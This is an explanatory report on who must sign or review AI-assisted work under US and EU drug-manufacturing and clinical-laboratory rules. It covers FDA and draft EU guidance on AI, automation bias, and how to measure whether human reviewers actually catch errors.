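# Human signatures on AI work in drug manufacturing and clinical laboratories

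## Who must sign what in drug making and laboratory testing

Drug makers and the laboratories that test patients' samples must have particular people review and approve the work before anyone relies on it. A batch of tablets stays in quarantine until someone with the power to reject it has approved its records. A biopsy report carries the signature of a person qualified to make the diagnosis. The rules for medicines are collectively called GxP, short for "good practice", with the x standing for the activity. GMP covers manufacturing, GLP covers laboratory safety studies and GCP covers clinical trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes and enforces these rules. In the European Union, the European Commission publishes the manufacturing guide and national authorities carry out inspections. US laboratories that test human samples for health care come under a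 separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers.

Many of the signature rules date from when people wrote all the procedures and filled in all the records. AI systems now draft or analyze some of that work, and the signature has become the step at which a person has to look at it. A signatory (the named person whose signature the rules require) may be vouching for quite different things depending on the document.

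### One batch of tablets in the United States

Suppose a firm makes a 500 mg painkiller tablet. The American rules for making it are in part 211 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR part 211), *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978). The current text is in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations.

Long before a batch is made, someone in the relevant department drafts a specification, the list of tests and limits that every batch has to meet, and the quality unit reviews and approves it. Under section 211.22, the quality unit ("quality control unit" in the regulation) is the part of the firm that must approve or reject everything from incoming ingredients and labels to the finished tablets. It must also approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength,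 quality or purity. Changes to a production procedure go back to the quality unit as well.

The master record comes next and is in effect the recipe. It lists each ingredient with its weight, gives complete manufacturing instructions, and sets the highest and lowest yield the firm will accept without an investigation. Section 211.186 requires one person to prepare, date and sign the master record, and a second person to check it independently, then date and sign it.

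Every batch gets its own batch record, which starts as a copy of the master that someone has checked for accuracy and signed. During production, staff record the dates, equipment, weights, test results and actual yield, as well as who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it. A second person examines each weighed ingredient and verifies its addition to the batch and the yield. The regulation has an exception directly relevant to AI: when automated equipment does one of these jobs, it allows one person to check the work instead of requiring the usual two people.

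Meanwhile, samples of the tablets go to the firm's laboratory. The analyst who performs a test initials or signs the record. Under section 211.194, a second person then initials or signs to show that they have reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. The laboratory has to keep all the data from each test, including the calculations and the graphs and spectra from the instrument, and the second person reviews this data more than the typed-up result.

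The last step is release, and section 211.192 requires the quality unit to review and approve all of a batch's production and control records before the firm releases or distributes it. If the yield is above the limit and nobody can explain why, or a tablet fails a test, the firm must investigate thoroughly, include other batches that the same fault may have affected, and write down its conclusions. Staff must also record and justify any deviation from a written procedure. Under section 211.22, the review is meant to ensure that no errors have occurred or that the firm has fully investigated those that have, so checking only that every box is filled in is not enough.

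American law gives this power to a unit and leaves the firm to set out in writing how the unit uses it. The people involved need suitable education, training or experience, but the regulation, unlike European law, does not create a licensed position for releasing batches.

### The same batch in the European Union

To sell the tablets in the EU, the firm needs a Qualified Person, a named individual who must certify each batch before release. The European Commission's *Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release* (2015), which is Annex 16 of the EU's GMP guide, sets out the duties and took effect in April 2016. The Commission removed two other annexes after new veterinary rules began to apply in July 2026, but Annex 16 remains in the guide, according to GMP Publishing's *Annexes 4 and 5 no Longer Included in the EU GMP Guide*.

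Annex 16 sets out three stages for releasing a batch: staff check its manufacture and testing, the Qualified Person certifies it, and only then can the firm move it into saleable stock. On the batch certificate, the Qualified Person gives their name, signature and the date under a statement that all manufacturing stages complied fully with EU GMP and with the marketing authorization, the license that defines the product. The Qualified Person also records the certification in a register, which the firm must keep available to the authorities for at least five years.

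The annex requires the Qualified Person to ensure three things personally: that the manufacturing license allows the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. The Qualified Person is also responsible for a further 21 points, but trained staff or outside parties may do the work. These points include nearly everything a patient would care about, such as complete records endorsed by appropriate personnel, test results that match the specification, and any investigations having gone far enough to support release. The annex acknowledges that the Qualified Person will need to rely on the firm's quality system, and says they should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded.

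When several factories share the work, a Qualified Person at each EU site can confirm that site's part, and the one who certifies the finished batch may take those confirmations into account. The certifying Qualified Person may also approve a batch that had an unexpected deviation, if it still meets its registered specifications and an assessment concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. The Qualified Person may therefore be relying on someone else's risk assessment of an event they did not see.

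Two other signatures come earlier, while a medicine is being tested. Under US GLP rules, a study director has overall responsibility for each animal or other nonclinical safety study and signs its final report. In a US drug trial, the clinical investigator signs a commitment to conduct or supervise the trial personally.

### A blood test and a biopsy

Clinical laboratories assign signatures differently from drug manufacturers. The CLIA regulations, the eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* (1990), set the conditions a laboratory must meet before it can test human specimens. Few of those conditions involve signing a result, as a routine blood test shows.

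When a physician orders a potassium measurement, the laboratory needs a written or electronic request from someone authorized by state law to order tests, as CMS explains in its manual for inspectors. The eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires the laboratory director to approve, sign and date each procedure, and each change to one, before staff use it. The procedure covers the steps and calculations, the normal range, the values that signal immediate danger to life, and what to do when a control result is outside its limits. Before testing any patient samples, the laboratory must show that the analyzer is as accurate and precise as the manufacturer established. On each day of testing, staff run two control samples at different concentrations, and both results must be within limits before the laboratory reports any patient's result.

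The analytic rules do not require anyone to sign the potassium result, but the laboratory records who performed the test. For laboratories doing the more complex kinds of testing, the eCFR's *Laboratory director responsibilities* requires the director to specify in writing whether a supervisor or the director must review a result before it goes to the physician. If no review is required, software can release the result under rules the laboratory has approved in advance, a practice known as autoverification.

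The same rules let one person direct up to five laboratories and require a visit to each only once every six months. A director who works at that limit will see hardly any individual results. The director signs the method and can hand duties to others, but "remains responsible for ensuring that all duties are properly performed". The legal definition of the test system to which such methods apply includes instructions, instruments, reagents and supplies but leaves out algorithms. An advisory workgroup proposed adding them in a report hosted by the CDC (2024).

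A biopsy works the other way round. Technicians prepare and stain the tissue, running a control slide alongside each special stain. A person with the qualifications that CLIA sets for this work, ordinarily a pathologist, examines the slides under a microscope and makes a diagnosis. A qualified person must sign the report, and if the signature is electronic, it must come from the individual who performed the examination and made the diagnosis. A colleague down the corridor who has not looked at the slides cannot release it. (Cytology, the reading of loose cells such as those in a cervical smear, has further rules on second reviews and on how many slides a person may read in a day.)

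### What an electronic signature has to contain

Most of this signing now happens on a screen. 21 CFR part 11, the eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), governs electronic signatures on records that FDA regulations require. These include the tablet batch record but not the CLIA biopsy report. An electronic signature that meets part 11 counts as equivalent to a handwritten one, so it can satisfy the 1978 requirement for a "full signature, handwritten" on the master record.

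Under Part 11, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The system must link the signature to its record so that nobody can copy or move it to another record by ordinary means. Each signature belongs to one individual. The organization must verify that individual's identity beforehand and may never reassign the signature. It must also have written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures.

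Part 11 has no provision on AI, but its definitions rule out software as a signatory. An electronic signature is a set of symbols that an individual executes, adopts or authorizes as the binding equivalent of "the individual's handwritten signature", and a program has no handwritten signature. It also has no personal identity to verify and cannot be held accountable for a falsified record. Nor can it sign with a person's credentials, because only their genuine owner may use them. A firm could let a program prepare a record, route it to the right person and fill in everything except the signature, and still comply with this part of the rules.

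Part 11 sets much looser requirements for what happens just before signing. A signature without biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password, but after the first signing in a continuous session, each later one needs only one component. A reviewer can therefore sign forty records in a row by entering a user code once and a password forty times. The mandatory audit trail must log entries and actions that create, modify or delete a record, but not that someone opened or read it. A signature with the meaning "review" can thus be formally valid even if there is no evidence that a review took place.

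### Three things a signature can attest

A signature may mean that the signer checked this particular batch or slide, that the signer approved the procedure that produced it, or that the signer answers for it, whoever did the checking. The signatures described above combine these three claims in different ways.

| Signature | Checked this item? | Approved the procedure? | Answers for what? |
|---|---|---|---|
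| Second reviewer of a US drug laboratory record | Yes, from the original data | No | The review |
| US quality unit, on a specification | No | Yes | The standard that later batches must meet |
| US quality unit, on a batch record | Yes, across all the records | Not by this signature | The decision to release |
| EU Qualified Person, on a batch certificate | Largely through other people's checks | Not by this signature | The compliance of the whole batch |
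| CLIA laboratory director, on a test procedure | No | Yes | The running of the laboratory |
| Pathologist, on a biopsy report | Yes, in person | No | The diagnosis |

The differences matter once software does part of the work. When an AI tool adds a comment to a potassium result, the director's signature on the procedure may be the only human approval, and that may be quite reasonable for a low-risk comment. But a quality unit that approved an AI tool to read batch records, then released tablets without reading any records itself, would have trouble complying with section 211.192, which requires the unit to review and approve the records of every batch.

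Answering for an item is different again, because the signer is responsible whether or not anyone checked it. A Qualified Person who signs a certificate without reading it is as responsible as one who reviewed the file carefully. This responsibility gives regulators and patients someone to hold to account afterwards, but it keeps a bad batch off the market only if the prospect of being held to account leads the signer to check, or to make sure that others have checked.

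### AI agents, automation bias and rubber-stamping

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. In a drug plant, an agent might notice that the yield of the painkiller batch was too high, pull the equipment logs and weighing records, identify a probable cause, and write the investigation report for the quality unit to approve. Engineers call a system human-in-the-loop when a person reviews its output before it takes effect. The signature rules already require a person to sign at that point, so a firm can add an agent without designing a new form of oversight.

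The person who signs may not check the work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The quality reviewer might accept the agent's explanation for the high yield because it sounds plausible. The reviewer might also overlook a missing cleaning record because the agent did not flag it. This second mistake is harder to notice because there is no statement on the page to disagree with.

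Hart (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pathology*, argues that pathologists bear the medical-legal responsibility for their reports and cannot delegate it to AI, so their tools must give them something they can verify. A program that marks a suspicious spot on a slide lets the pathologist check that spot. If a program reports only a 71% probability of cancer, the pathologist must either accept the figure without understanding it or reread the whole slide. Hart suggests that a tool with 95% accuracy that takes 30 minutes to verify may be far less useful than one with 90% accuracy that takes 30 seconds. The argument draws on theories of mental workload and published case studies, and Hart notes that no controlled trial has tested the framework. But if checking an item takes as long as redoing the work, the firm saves time only when the signer skips some of the checking.

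Signing without a real check is an old problem. CGS, a contractor that handles claims for the US Medicare program, warns in *Acceptable Methods of Signing Records/Test Orders and Findings* that automatic signature systems are not the same as electronic signatures, since some of them do not require or even allow the provider to review an entry before signing. CGS does not accept records marked "Signed but not read". Few signers admit that they didn't read a record, so an outsider needs another way to tell whether they did.

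Rubber-stamping here means signing without a check that could have found an error, with the result that the signer approves wrong work about as often as right work. That can be measured. Take a set of items whose correctness is known, and let *c* be the share of the wrong ones that the signer rejects (the catch rate) and *f* the share of the right ones that the signer rejects. Sending an item back for correction counts as rejecting it. The signature carries information about the item only to the extent that *c* is larger than *f*. In terms of odds:

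odds that an approved item is wrong = odds before review × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)

If *c* equals *f*, the fraction is 1 and approval has changed nothing.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 investigation reports and 50 are wrong. One reviewer sends back 40 of the 50 wrong reports and 38 of the 950 right ones, so *c* is 80% and *f* is 4%. Of the 922 reports this reviewer approves, 10 are wrong, or about 1%. A second reviewer sends back 4% of the wrong reports and 4% of the right ones, which is 2 wrong reports and 38 right ones. Of the 960 reports this reviewer approves, 48 are wrong, or 5%, the same rate as before review. A manager who saw only the two approval rates, 92% and 96%, would have little reason to prefer either reviewer. A third reviewer who sent back 30% of the reports at random would look the strictest, but 5% of the approved reports would still be wrong.

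For the same reason, neither *c* nor *f* is enough alone. A signer who rejects everything catches every error, and one who approves everything never rejects good work. The firm needs both numbers, but it can calculate them only if it knows which items were wrong, and in routine work it usually does not. One way around this is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the items under review.

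The measure also does not distinguish a lazy reviewer from one who has no way to catch the error. Suppose the quality reviewer reads every word of the agent's report but cannot see the weighing records behind it. If the agent has misread a weight and the report is otherwise coherent, the reviewer will approve it as readily as a correct one, which this definition counts as rubber-stamping. Telling the reviewer to read more carefully would not change that, but access to the weighing records might.

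## What US drug rules and FDA guidance say about AI behind a signature

Part 211, the set of rules behind the tablet batch, applies to the use of AI even though it does not mention AI, because it governs how a firm makes and approves a drug, whatever tools the staff use. It is also binding, and a drug made in breach of it is legally adulterated even if nobody can find anything wrong with the tablets.

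Guidance has less force than the rules. FDA uses it to explain how it currently reads them, and a firm may use another approach that meets the law. Draft guidance has even less force, since FDA publishes it to collect comments and marks it as not for implementation. Officials' remarks and warning letters, the public letters in which FDA tells a firm that it has significantly violated the law, do not create new rules either. Firms study both because they show what FDA will treat as a violation.

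### When a machine replaces one of two people

The binding rule closest to AI is section 211.68, which covers computers and other automatic equipment (eCFR, *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, text as of August 2026). Paragraph (a) lets a firm use such equipment to make, pack and hold drugs if staff routinely calibrate, inspect or check it under a written program. Paragraph (b) requires the firm to check a computer system's inputs and outputs for accuracy. The "degree and frequency" of these checks depend on the system's complexity and reliability, so a firm may check a simple, proven system less often than a complicated new one.

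Paragraph (c) lets automated equipment replace one of the two people in a two-person check if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". This applies to weighing and adding ingredients, calculating yields, cleaning and maintaining equipment, and the significant steps that staff enter in the batch record. If a computer-controlled dispenser weighs the painkiller's active ingredient and adds it to the mixer, the firm needs only one trained person to check the dispenser's work.

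FDA added this paragraph in its *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008) and presented it as a clarification. It had taken the same position in 1978, but firms kept asking about it as computer control spread. FDA's replies in the document to companies that wanted to go further are more revealing.

Some of them argued that a validated system (one with documented testing that it does what it is meant to do) needs no human check at all if it has real-time alarms. FDA rejected this argument. It had written in 1995 that computers malfunction, and that a malfunction could lose critical information or lead a firm to distribute a defective drug. It had also said that no automated system could completely substitute for human oversight, and it still held that view in 2008. FDA let manufacturers decide how much checking to do, based on the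 level of automation and the nature of the system. Nobody has to witness each addition when a process adds ingredients continuously over a long period. Nobody normally has to redo the machine's arithmetic by hand either, and FDA reworded the paragraph to make that clear.

One commenter argued that validation is itself an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person watching, so the second person should only have to confirm that the system is properly validated. FDA agreed that validation matters but would not accept it in place of a check on how the equipment actually performed.

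A machine can also replace only the person who does a step, not the person who checks it. A commenter described a worker who adds an ingredient by hand while a scanner reads the bar codes to confirm the ingredient is correct, and asked FDA to count the scanner as the second checker. FDA acknowledged that such systems might be possible but declined. A broader version of the request would have let machines alone check people's work, and let machines both do a step and check it.

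FDA turned down a similar request about laboratory records, where a second person reviews the original data. It reasoned that a person normally starts an automated test and makes sure the equipment works, so that person is the first and the reviewer is the second. This reasoning fits an analyzer that an analyst loads and switches on. It applies much less well to an AI agent that picks the test, runs it and interprets the result, but the laboratory review is still not on the list in paragraph (c).

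The list in paragraph (c) does not include the two signatures on the master record or the quality unit's review of batch records. FDA said in 2008 that even when a computer issues the blank batch record, a person must verify that it is the correct one and that it is accurate and complete. Paragraph (c) therefore helps a firm whose AI controls a dispenser, but not one whose AI writes the master record or reads the finished batch record for the quality unit.

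### The 2025 draft guidance on AI

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI that produces information or data to support a regulatory decision on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A footnote extends the term "regulatory decision" beyond FDA's own decisions on applications to what companies do to comply with the rules, including GMP. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), the part of FDA responsible for most medicines, prepared the draft with six other parts of the agency.

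The guidance does not cover drug discovery or uses that only improve a firm's efficiency, such as allocating resources or drafting a submission to FDA, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. It is unclear whether the guidance covers an agent that drafts the investigation into the high tablet yield. Drafting resembles the excluded office work, but if the agent names the wrong cause and the quality unit accepts it, a bad batch may reach patients, and the exclusion would not apply. FDA encourages firms to ask it early if they are unsure.

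For uses within its scope, FDA recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and any other evidence the firm will use with it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
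7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

The third step determines how much work the later steps involve. FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model. For a high-risk model, it may ask for a full account of the design, training data and results on independent test data, and the model has to meet stricter performance criteria.

Model risk combines two ratings that the firm makes separately. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong answer would be, based on both the severity and the probability of the harm. The firm rates the consequence without regard to how it uses the model. FDA provides a grid rather than a formula for combining the two, and the risk goes up as either rating does.

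The draft gives an example from manufacturing. A firm sells an injectable drug in multidose vials and wants an AI camera system to assess the fill level of every vial to determine whether it meets the volume specification. If vials don't meet it, a nurse may be unable to draw up the labeled amount, or may pool several vials for one dose, and either could lead to a medication error. The consequence is therefore high. But the camera system's influence is low, because the firm also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. Together, these make the risk medium.

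*AI/ML* (Tian, 2026) gives a second manufacturing example. These slides are by FDA staff and carry a disclaimer that they do not represent FDA policy. In the example, a neural network adjusts the feed of ingredients on a continuous tablet line to keep the active ingredient at the right concentration. A near-infrared sensor separately monitors the blend so that the line can divert bad material. The table lists these two cases alongside the draft's example from clinical trials, in which a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction.

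| What the AI does | Other evidence on the question | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts trial participants into home or inpatient monitoring | None | High | High | High |
| Assesses the fill level of each vial | Measured sample from every batch | Low | High | Medium |
| Keeps a powder blend at the right strength | Near-infrared sensor | Medium | High | Medium |

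The grid is coarse, since low and medium influence both lead to medium risk here, and FDA acknowledges that the assessment takes expert judgment. But it shows that a firm can affect the risk by changing how much other evidence it uses. If the vial maker stopped measuring samples, the camera would be the only evidence on volume, and by the reasoning in the trial example the risk would become high.

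The camera's influence was lower because a measurement could contradict it. A person who signed after looking only at the camera's result would add no such measurement, and the draft gives no example of a human signature alone lowering the rating.

FDA makes one direct recommendation about human reviewers. If the context of use includes a "human in the loop", the firm should evaluate how the human and the AI perform as a team, not just the model alone. Suppose a firm tests its investigation agent and finds that 95% of its reports are correct. To follow FDA's recommendation, it would also need to estimate how often the quality reviewer catches the incorrect reports and how often the reviewer sends back correct ones. FDA doesn't set a minimum score for the team or say how to run such a test, but a firm that ran one would learn whether its reviewers were approving reports without properly checking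 them.

The draft does not change who is responsible. According to a footnote, section 211.68 and the quality unit's duties under section 211.22 apply to AI in manufacturing, and the quality unit is ultimately responsible for the quality of the final drug.

If a model falls short at step seven, the firm can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously or give it more development data, put controls around it, change the modeling approach, or revise or drop the planned use. The performance of a model that passes can still decline when incoming data no longer resemble the data it was trained on, so FDA recommends continuous monitoring, with more oversight for riskier models. It also recommends repeating parts of the plan when a change affects performance.

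### Final, draft and planned guidance

FDA had not finalized the 2025 draft by mid-2026. CDER's own web page, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still called it a draft in June, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as pending finalization. (Readers looking for a final version may need a different search term. Since an executive order in September 2026, federal agencies have been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as FDA (2026) explains on its website.)

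On January 14, 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten guiding principles for good AI practice. FDA (2026) wrote that the principles are meant to "inform, enhance, and promote" the use of AI for generating evidence throughout a drug's life cycle. The two regulators otherwise write separate rules, so shared principles are useful to a firm that sells the same tablets in the United States and Europe. The principles are not binding, and CDER describes them on its web page as principles that companies "can consider".

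FDA's *Computer Software Assurance* is final, though it too is nonbinding, and it covers the production of medical devices, not drugs. It describes a risk-based approach to establishing confidence in the software that runs production or the quality system. A drug maker can borrow this approach, but the document does not explain how FDA would apply it to an AI agent that drafts batch records.

CDER plans to fill some of the gap. In July 2026 it added to its agenda a supplement on computer software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The February edition, FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), already included a separate guidance on AI and machine learning in pharmaceutical manufacturing. CDER says it is not bound to issue everything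 on the list. The February agenda consists of new and revised drafts, so the first published version of the manufacturing guidance would still be open for comment.

The timing is also uncertain because several FDA leaders have left. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all gone by late July. The acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, the CDER contact for the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading and governing the agency-wide work.

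### Clearing every output or checking by risk

While the guidance was pending, FDA took a position through enforcement. In an April 2026 warning letter to the drug maker Purolea, it wrote that an authorized human in the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, then CDER's acting director, went slightly further in remarks to the trade publication Inside Health Policy. He called AI a legitimate aid but said that an "expert human representative" of the quality unit must review, clear and authorize any output before the firm acts on it. He also said FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation. Health Law Advisor, a blog of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, quoted the remarks in an article that the National Law Review (2026) reprinted on May 28. *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders* (Jensen,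 2026) reports that Davis was named CDER's permanent director from September, which gives him more authority to act on those remarks.

A literal reading of "any output" is hard to reconcile with FDA's own guidance. If the vial line fills 20,000 vials a day and the camera produces a result for each, someone from the quality unit would have to clear 20,000 results a day, and the firm would have little reason to install the camera. Yet FDA used this system as its example of a medium-risk use and described people measuring a sample. Section 211.68 also weighs against a literal reading, because it scales the checks on a computer's output to the system's complexity and reliability.

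Most of the conflict disappears when documents drafted by AI are considered separately from AI verdicts on single vials. The Purolea letter was about specifications, procedures and master production records. Section 211.22 already required the quality unit to approve procedures and specifications, whoever wrote them, and a firm cannot skip some of those approvals because its drafting software has a good record. Clearing every AI output is therefore not a new requirement for documents like these. The regulations never required the quality unit to sign for each vial, so a firm can decide how much human checking the AI's vial verdicts need according to risk, as long as it does some.

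FDA's 2008 replies support this reading. The agency insisted on a human check of every automated system but let the manufacturer decide how detailed and frequent the check should be. Tian's slides, which carry a disclaimer, recommend both a human in the loop and a risk-based approach. The enforcement language and the software guidance are therefore compatible on whether a person must be involved, but they do not settle how thoroughly that person has to check.

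Lawyers and industry bodies mostly read the letter as applying existing law. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) connects the violations to two existing regulations, and ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, published the comment that FDA "is not creating a new standard for AI". AGG's *Won’t Get Fooled Again* focuses on the company's complete reliance on AI without human involvement, and notes that FDA sees benefits in AI for product development. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) describes the letter as FDA's first about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool.

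Health Law Advisor suggests that FDA could adopt a "reasonable basis" standard for how much review is required, under which a firm would review less as the validated reliability of its tool increased. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer cut the share of wrong investigation reports from 5% to about 1%. An agent that was wrong only 1% of the time would produce reports that good before anyone read them. A firm might reasonably give those reports a lighter review, provided it has tested the agent on cases like the ones it now handles and keeps testing. It could not skip the review, because FDA refused in 2008 to let validation replace a check on actual performance.

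FDA has not said in any publication that the lighter review would be acceptable. The lawyers at Epstein Becker Green expect quality staff to be cautious as a result, because FDA could hold them responsible if they decided to review less and an error went undetected. The lawyers also suggest a voluntary program in which FDA would assess AI tools itself, as it already does for some tools used in drug development, so that each manufacturer would not have to validate the same product alone.

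If an AI agent screens 1,000 entries in a batch record and flags 12, a quality unit that looks only at those 12 has cleared every recommendation the agent made, but it has also relied on the agent to rule out problems in the other 988. Section 211.192 requires the quality unit to review the whole batch record, including those 988. For material that no regulation requires the quality unit to review in full, the firm has to decide for itself whether an agent's "no problem found" is an output that a person must clear.

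## What the draft European rules ask of the human reviewer

FDA has so far fitted AI into rules it wrote for people and ordinary software, while the European Union is preparing a separate annex on AI for its GMP guide. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided in 2025 to give AI its own annex while revising Annex 11, the part of the guide on computer systems, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025). The inspectors wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspection authorities from inside and outside the EU. The European Commission opened the six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, for comment in July 2025.

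Companies do not have to follow a draft. Even a final annex is guidance for interpreting the EU's GMP principles, according to the first page of the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011). Companies study the draft anyway because the inspectors who wrote it come from the authorities that will apply the final version.

### Which models may do critical work

The draft covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static, deterministic models in these applications. A static model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. For example, an image classifier trained to tell cracked vials from good ones can meet both conditions if its parameters are frozen after training.

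The draft excludes models that keep learning and models whose output may vary for the same input. It also excludes generative AI and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots and most agents that draft documents. It states that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications". *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that the word "agent" does not appear in the text. Whether an agent is excluded from critical work therefore depends on its properties, and one built on an LLM is excluded.

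The European draft, unlike FDA in the Purolea letter, would not let a company use an LLM for critical work even if a person cleared every sentence.

How much this rules out depends on what "direct" means, which the draft does not settle. A company might argue that an LLM's draft report on the high tablet yield has no direct impact on the tablets, because nothing happens until a person approves it. An inspector could reply that the person will rely on the report when deciding whether the batch is fit for release.

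The draft still allows LLMs in non-critical work if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use, which it calls human-in-the-loop. It does not require the company to measure how well those staff do this, although the company may apply the annex's other principles where they fit.

### The people involved before and after launch

Most of the human work on a permitted model comes before anyone uses it. Suppose a company wants to use a camera and an image classifier to inspect filled vials for cracks and particles. Under clause 3.1, a process subject matter expert, here someone who knows vial inspection well, is responsible for describing the model's task and the inputs it will receive, including rare variations. The company must approve this description before acceptance testing starts.

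Clause 4.2 makes the same kind of expert responsible for the acceptance criteria, the minimum scores the model has to reach. These too need approval before the test, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. The suggested measures include sensitivity, the share of defective vials that the model detects, and specificity, the share of good vials that it accepts.

Under clause 4.3, the criteria should be "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces", and the draft states that the company should therefore know how well the old process performed. (The clause cites clause 2.7 of the revised Annex 11, which is about security, but the matching rule, that a new system must not increase the overall risk, is in clause 2.8.) Drapeau doubts that many companies could comply, since most have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate.

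Clause 8.2 requires a review of the features behind the model's decisions before anyone approves the test results. The system might produce heat maps showing which parts of each image led it to reject a vial. If the bright areas follow a reflection on the glass instead of a crack, the reviewer has a reason to withhold approval even when the scores are good. This review uses the test data, so it does not require anyone to study a heat map for every vial in production.

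Under clause 9.2, the company should set a confidence threshold and consider having the model mark an outcome as "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The draft does not specify who then decides, but it would presumably be a person. That person would get unusually hard vials, so their catch rate might be lower than one measured on ordinary vials. They would also never see the vials that the model misjudged with high confidence.

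Once the model is running, the company has to monitor its performance and check that the incoming data still resemble the data it was designed for. Two more clauses apply when the model only advises a person who makes the decision.

### Less testing of the model, more monitoring of the reviewer

Clause 3.3 applies where a model gives input to a human operator's decision and "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". The company must then write the operator's responsibility into the description of intended use. The operator's training and consistent performance "should be monitored like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of the process. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model".

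Together, the clauses let a company test its model less if it monitors the reviewer more. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by a compliance consultant, also interprets them as this trade-off and describes the human side as harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Drapeau likewise writes that the less assurance a company has about the model, the more it needs about the people.

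The arithmetic behind such a trade is simple. Let *m* be the share of defects that the model catches and *h* the share of the model's misses that the reviewer catches. The share that gets past both is:

undetected share = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *h*)

If thorough testing has shown that the model catches 90% of defects, a reviewer who finds 80% of the rest leaves 2% of all defects undetected. If light testing supports a figure of only 70%, the reviewer must find 93% of the rest to achieve the same result. A company that does not know *h*, the share of the remaining defects that the reviewer finds, cannot tell whether the reviewer has made up for the missing tests. It would need monitoring to find out.

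The draft does not specify how much testing a company may drop when a person reviews the results, or how well that reviewer must then perform. It also ties the monitoring duty to reduced testing, so by the wording of clause 3.3, a company that tests its model fully and still has someone approve each result need not measure that person's performance. FDA's 2025 draft is broader, recommending that the human and the AI be evaluated as a team whenever the planned use includes a human in the loop.

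The trade may also save less work than it appears to. Measuring *h* requires a set of items with known answers. Preparing and verifying such a set is a large part of testing a model, and once the company has one, running the model on it takes little extra effort.

### Evidence that a reviewer is consistent

Training certificates and approval rates would not be enough, since a reviewer who approves everything is consistent but catches no errors. The company would need to measure how often each reviewer catches errors and how often they wrongly reject correct outputs, using a test that includes realistic model errors. It could show the same person some of the items again weeks later to see whether their decisions change, and give the same items to several reviewers to see whether they agree. The test would also need enough items of each important type. Clause 5.2 requires test sets for models,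 including their subgroups, to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. The draft has no such clause for tests of people, but their results would be just as uninformative with too few items.

Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers working under normal time pressure can spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, or an altered fact. He compares this with the media fill, a test in which staff perform a sterile filling process with a nutrient broth in place of the drug. Growth in the broth means that the staff and equipment together have failed, however good each looked separately. He would qualify a reviewer for a single system, version and use, and reassess the reviewer when any of these changes. A reviewer who could find the mistakes of last year's software may be unprepared for the different mistakes of its replacement.

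Reviewers who score well on single items can still miss a pattern of errors. Pharmaceutical Online describes reviewers who approved a tool's incorrect classifications of deviations because each one looked plausible by itself. The company saw the pattern only when it compared months of results by site. A company would therefore need someone to look at trends across outputs as well as someone to check each one.

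### A vial inspector whose catch rate nobody measured

Suppose an inspector examines 20,000 vials a day by eye and rejects 80 of them. The company wants to replace the inspector with a model that catches 85% of the defects in its test set. Nobody has ever tested the inspector on vials with known defects, and the daily figure of 80 rejections is compatible with very different levels of skill:

| | Strong inspector | Weak inspector |
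|---|---|---|
| Defective vials in the day's 20,000 | 80 | 120 |
| Defective vials rejected | 76 | 72 |
| Good vials rejected | 4 | 8 |
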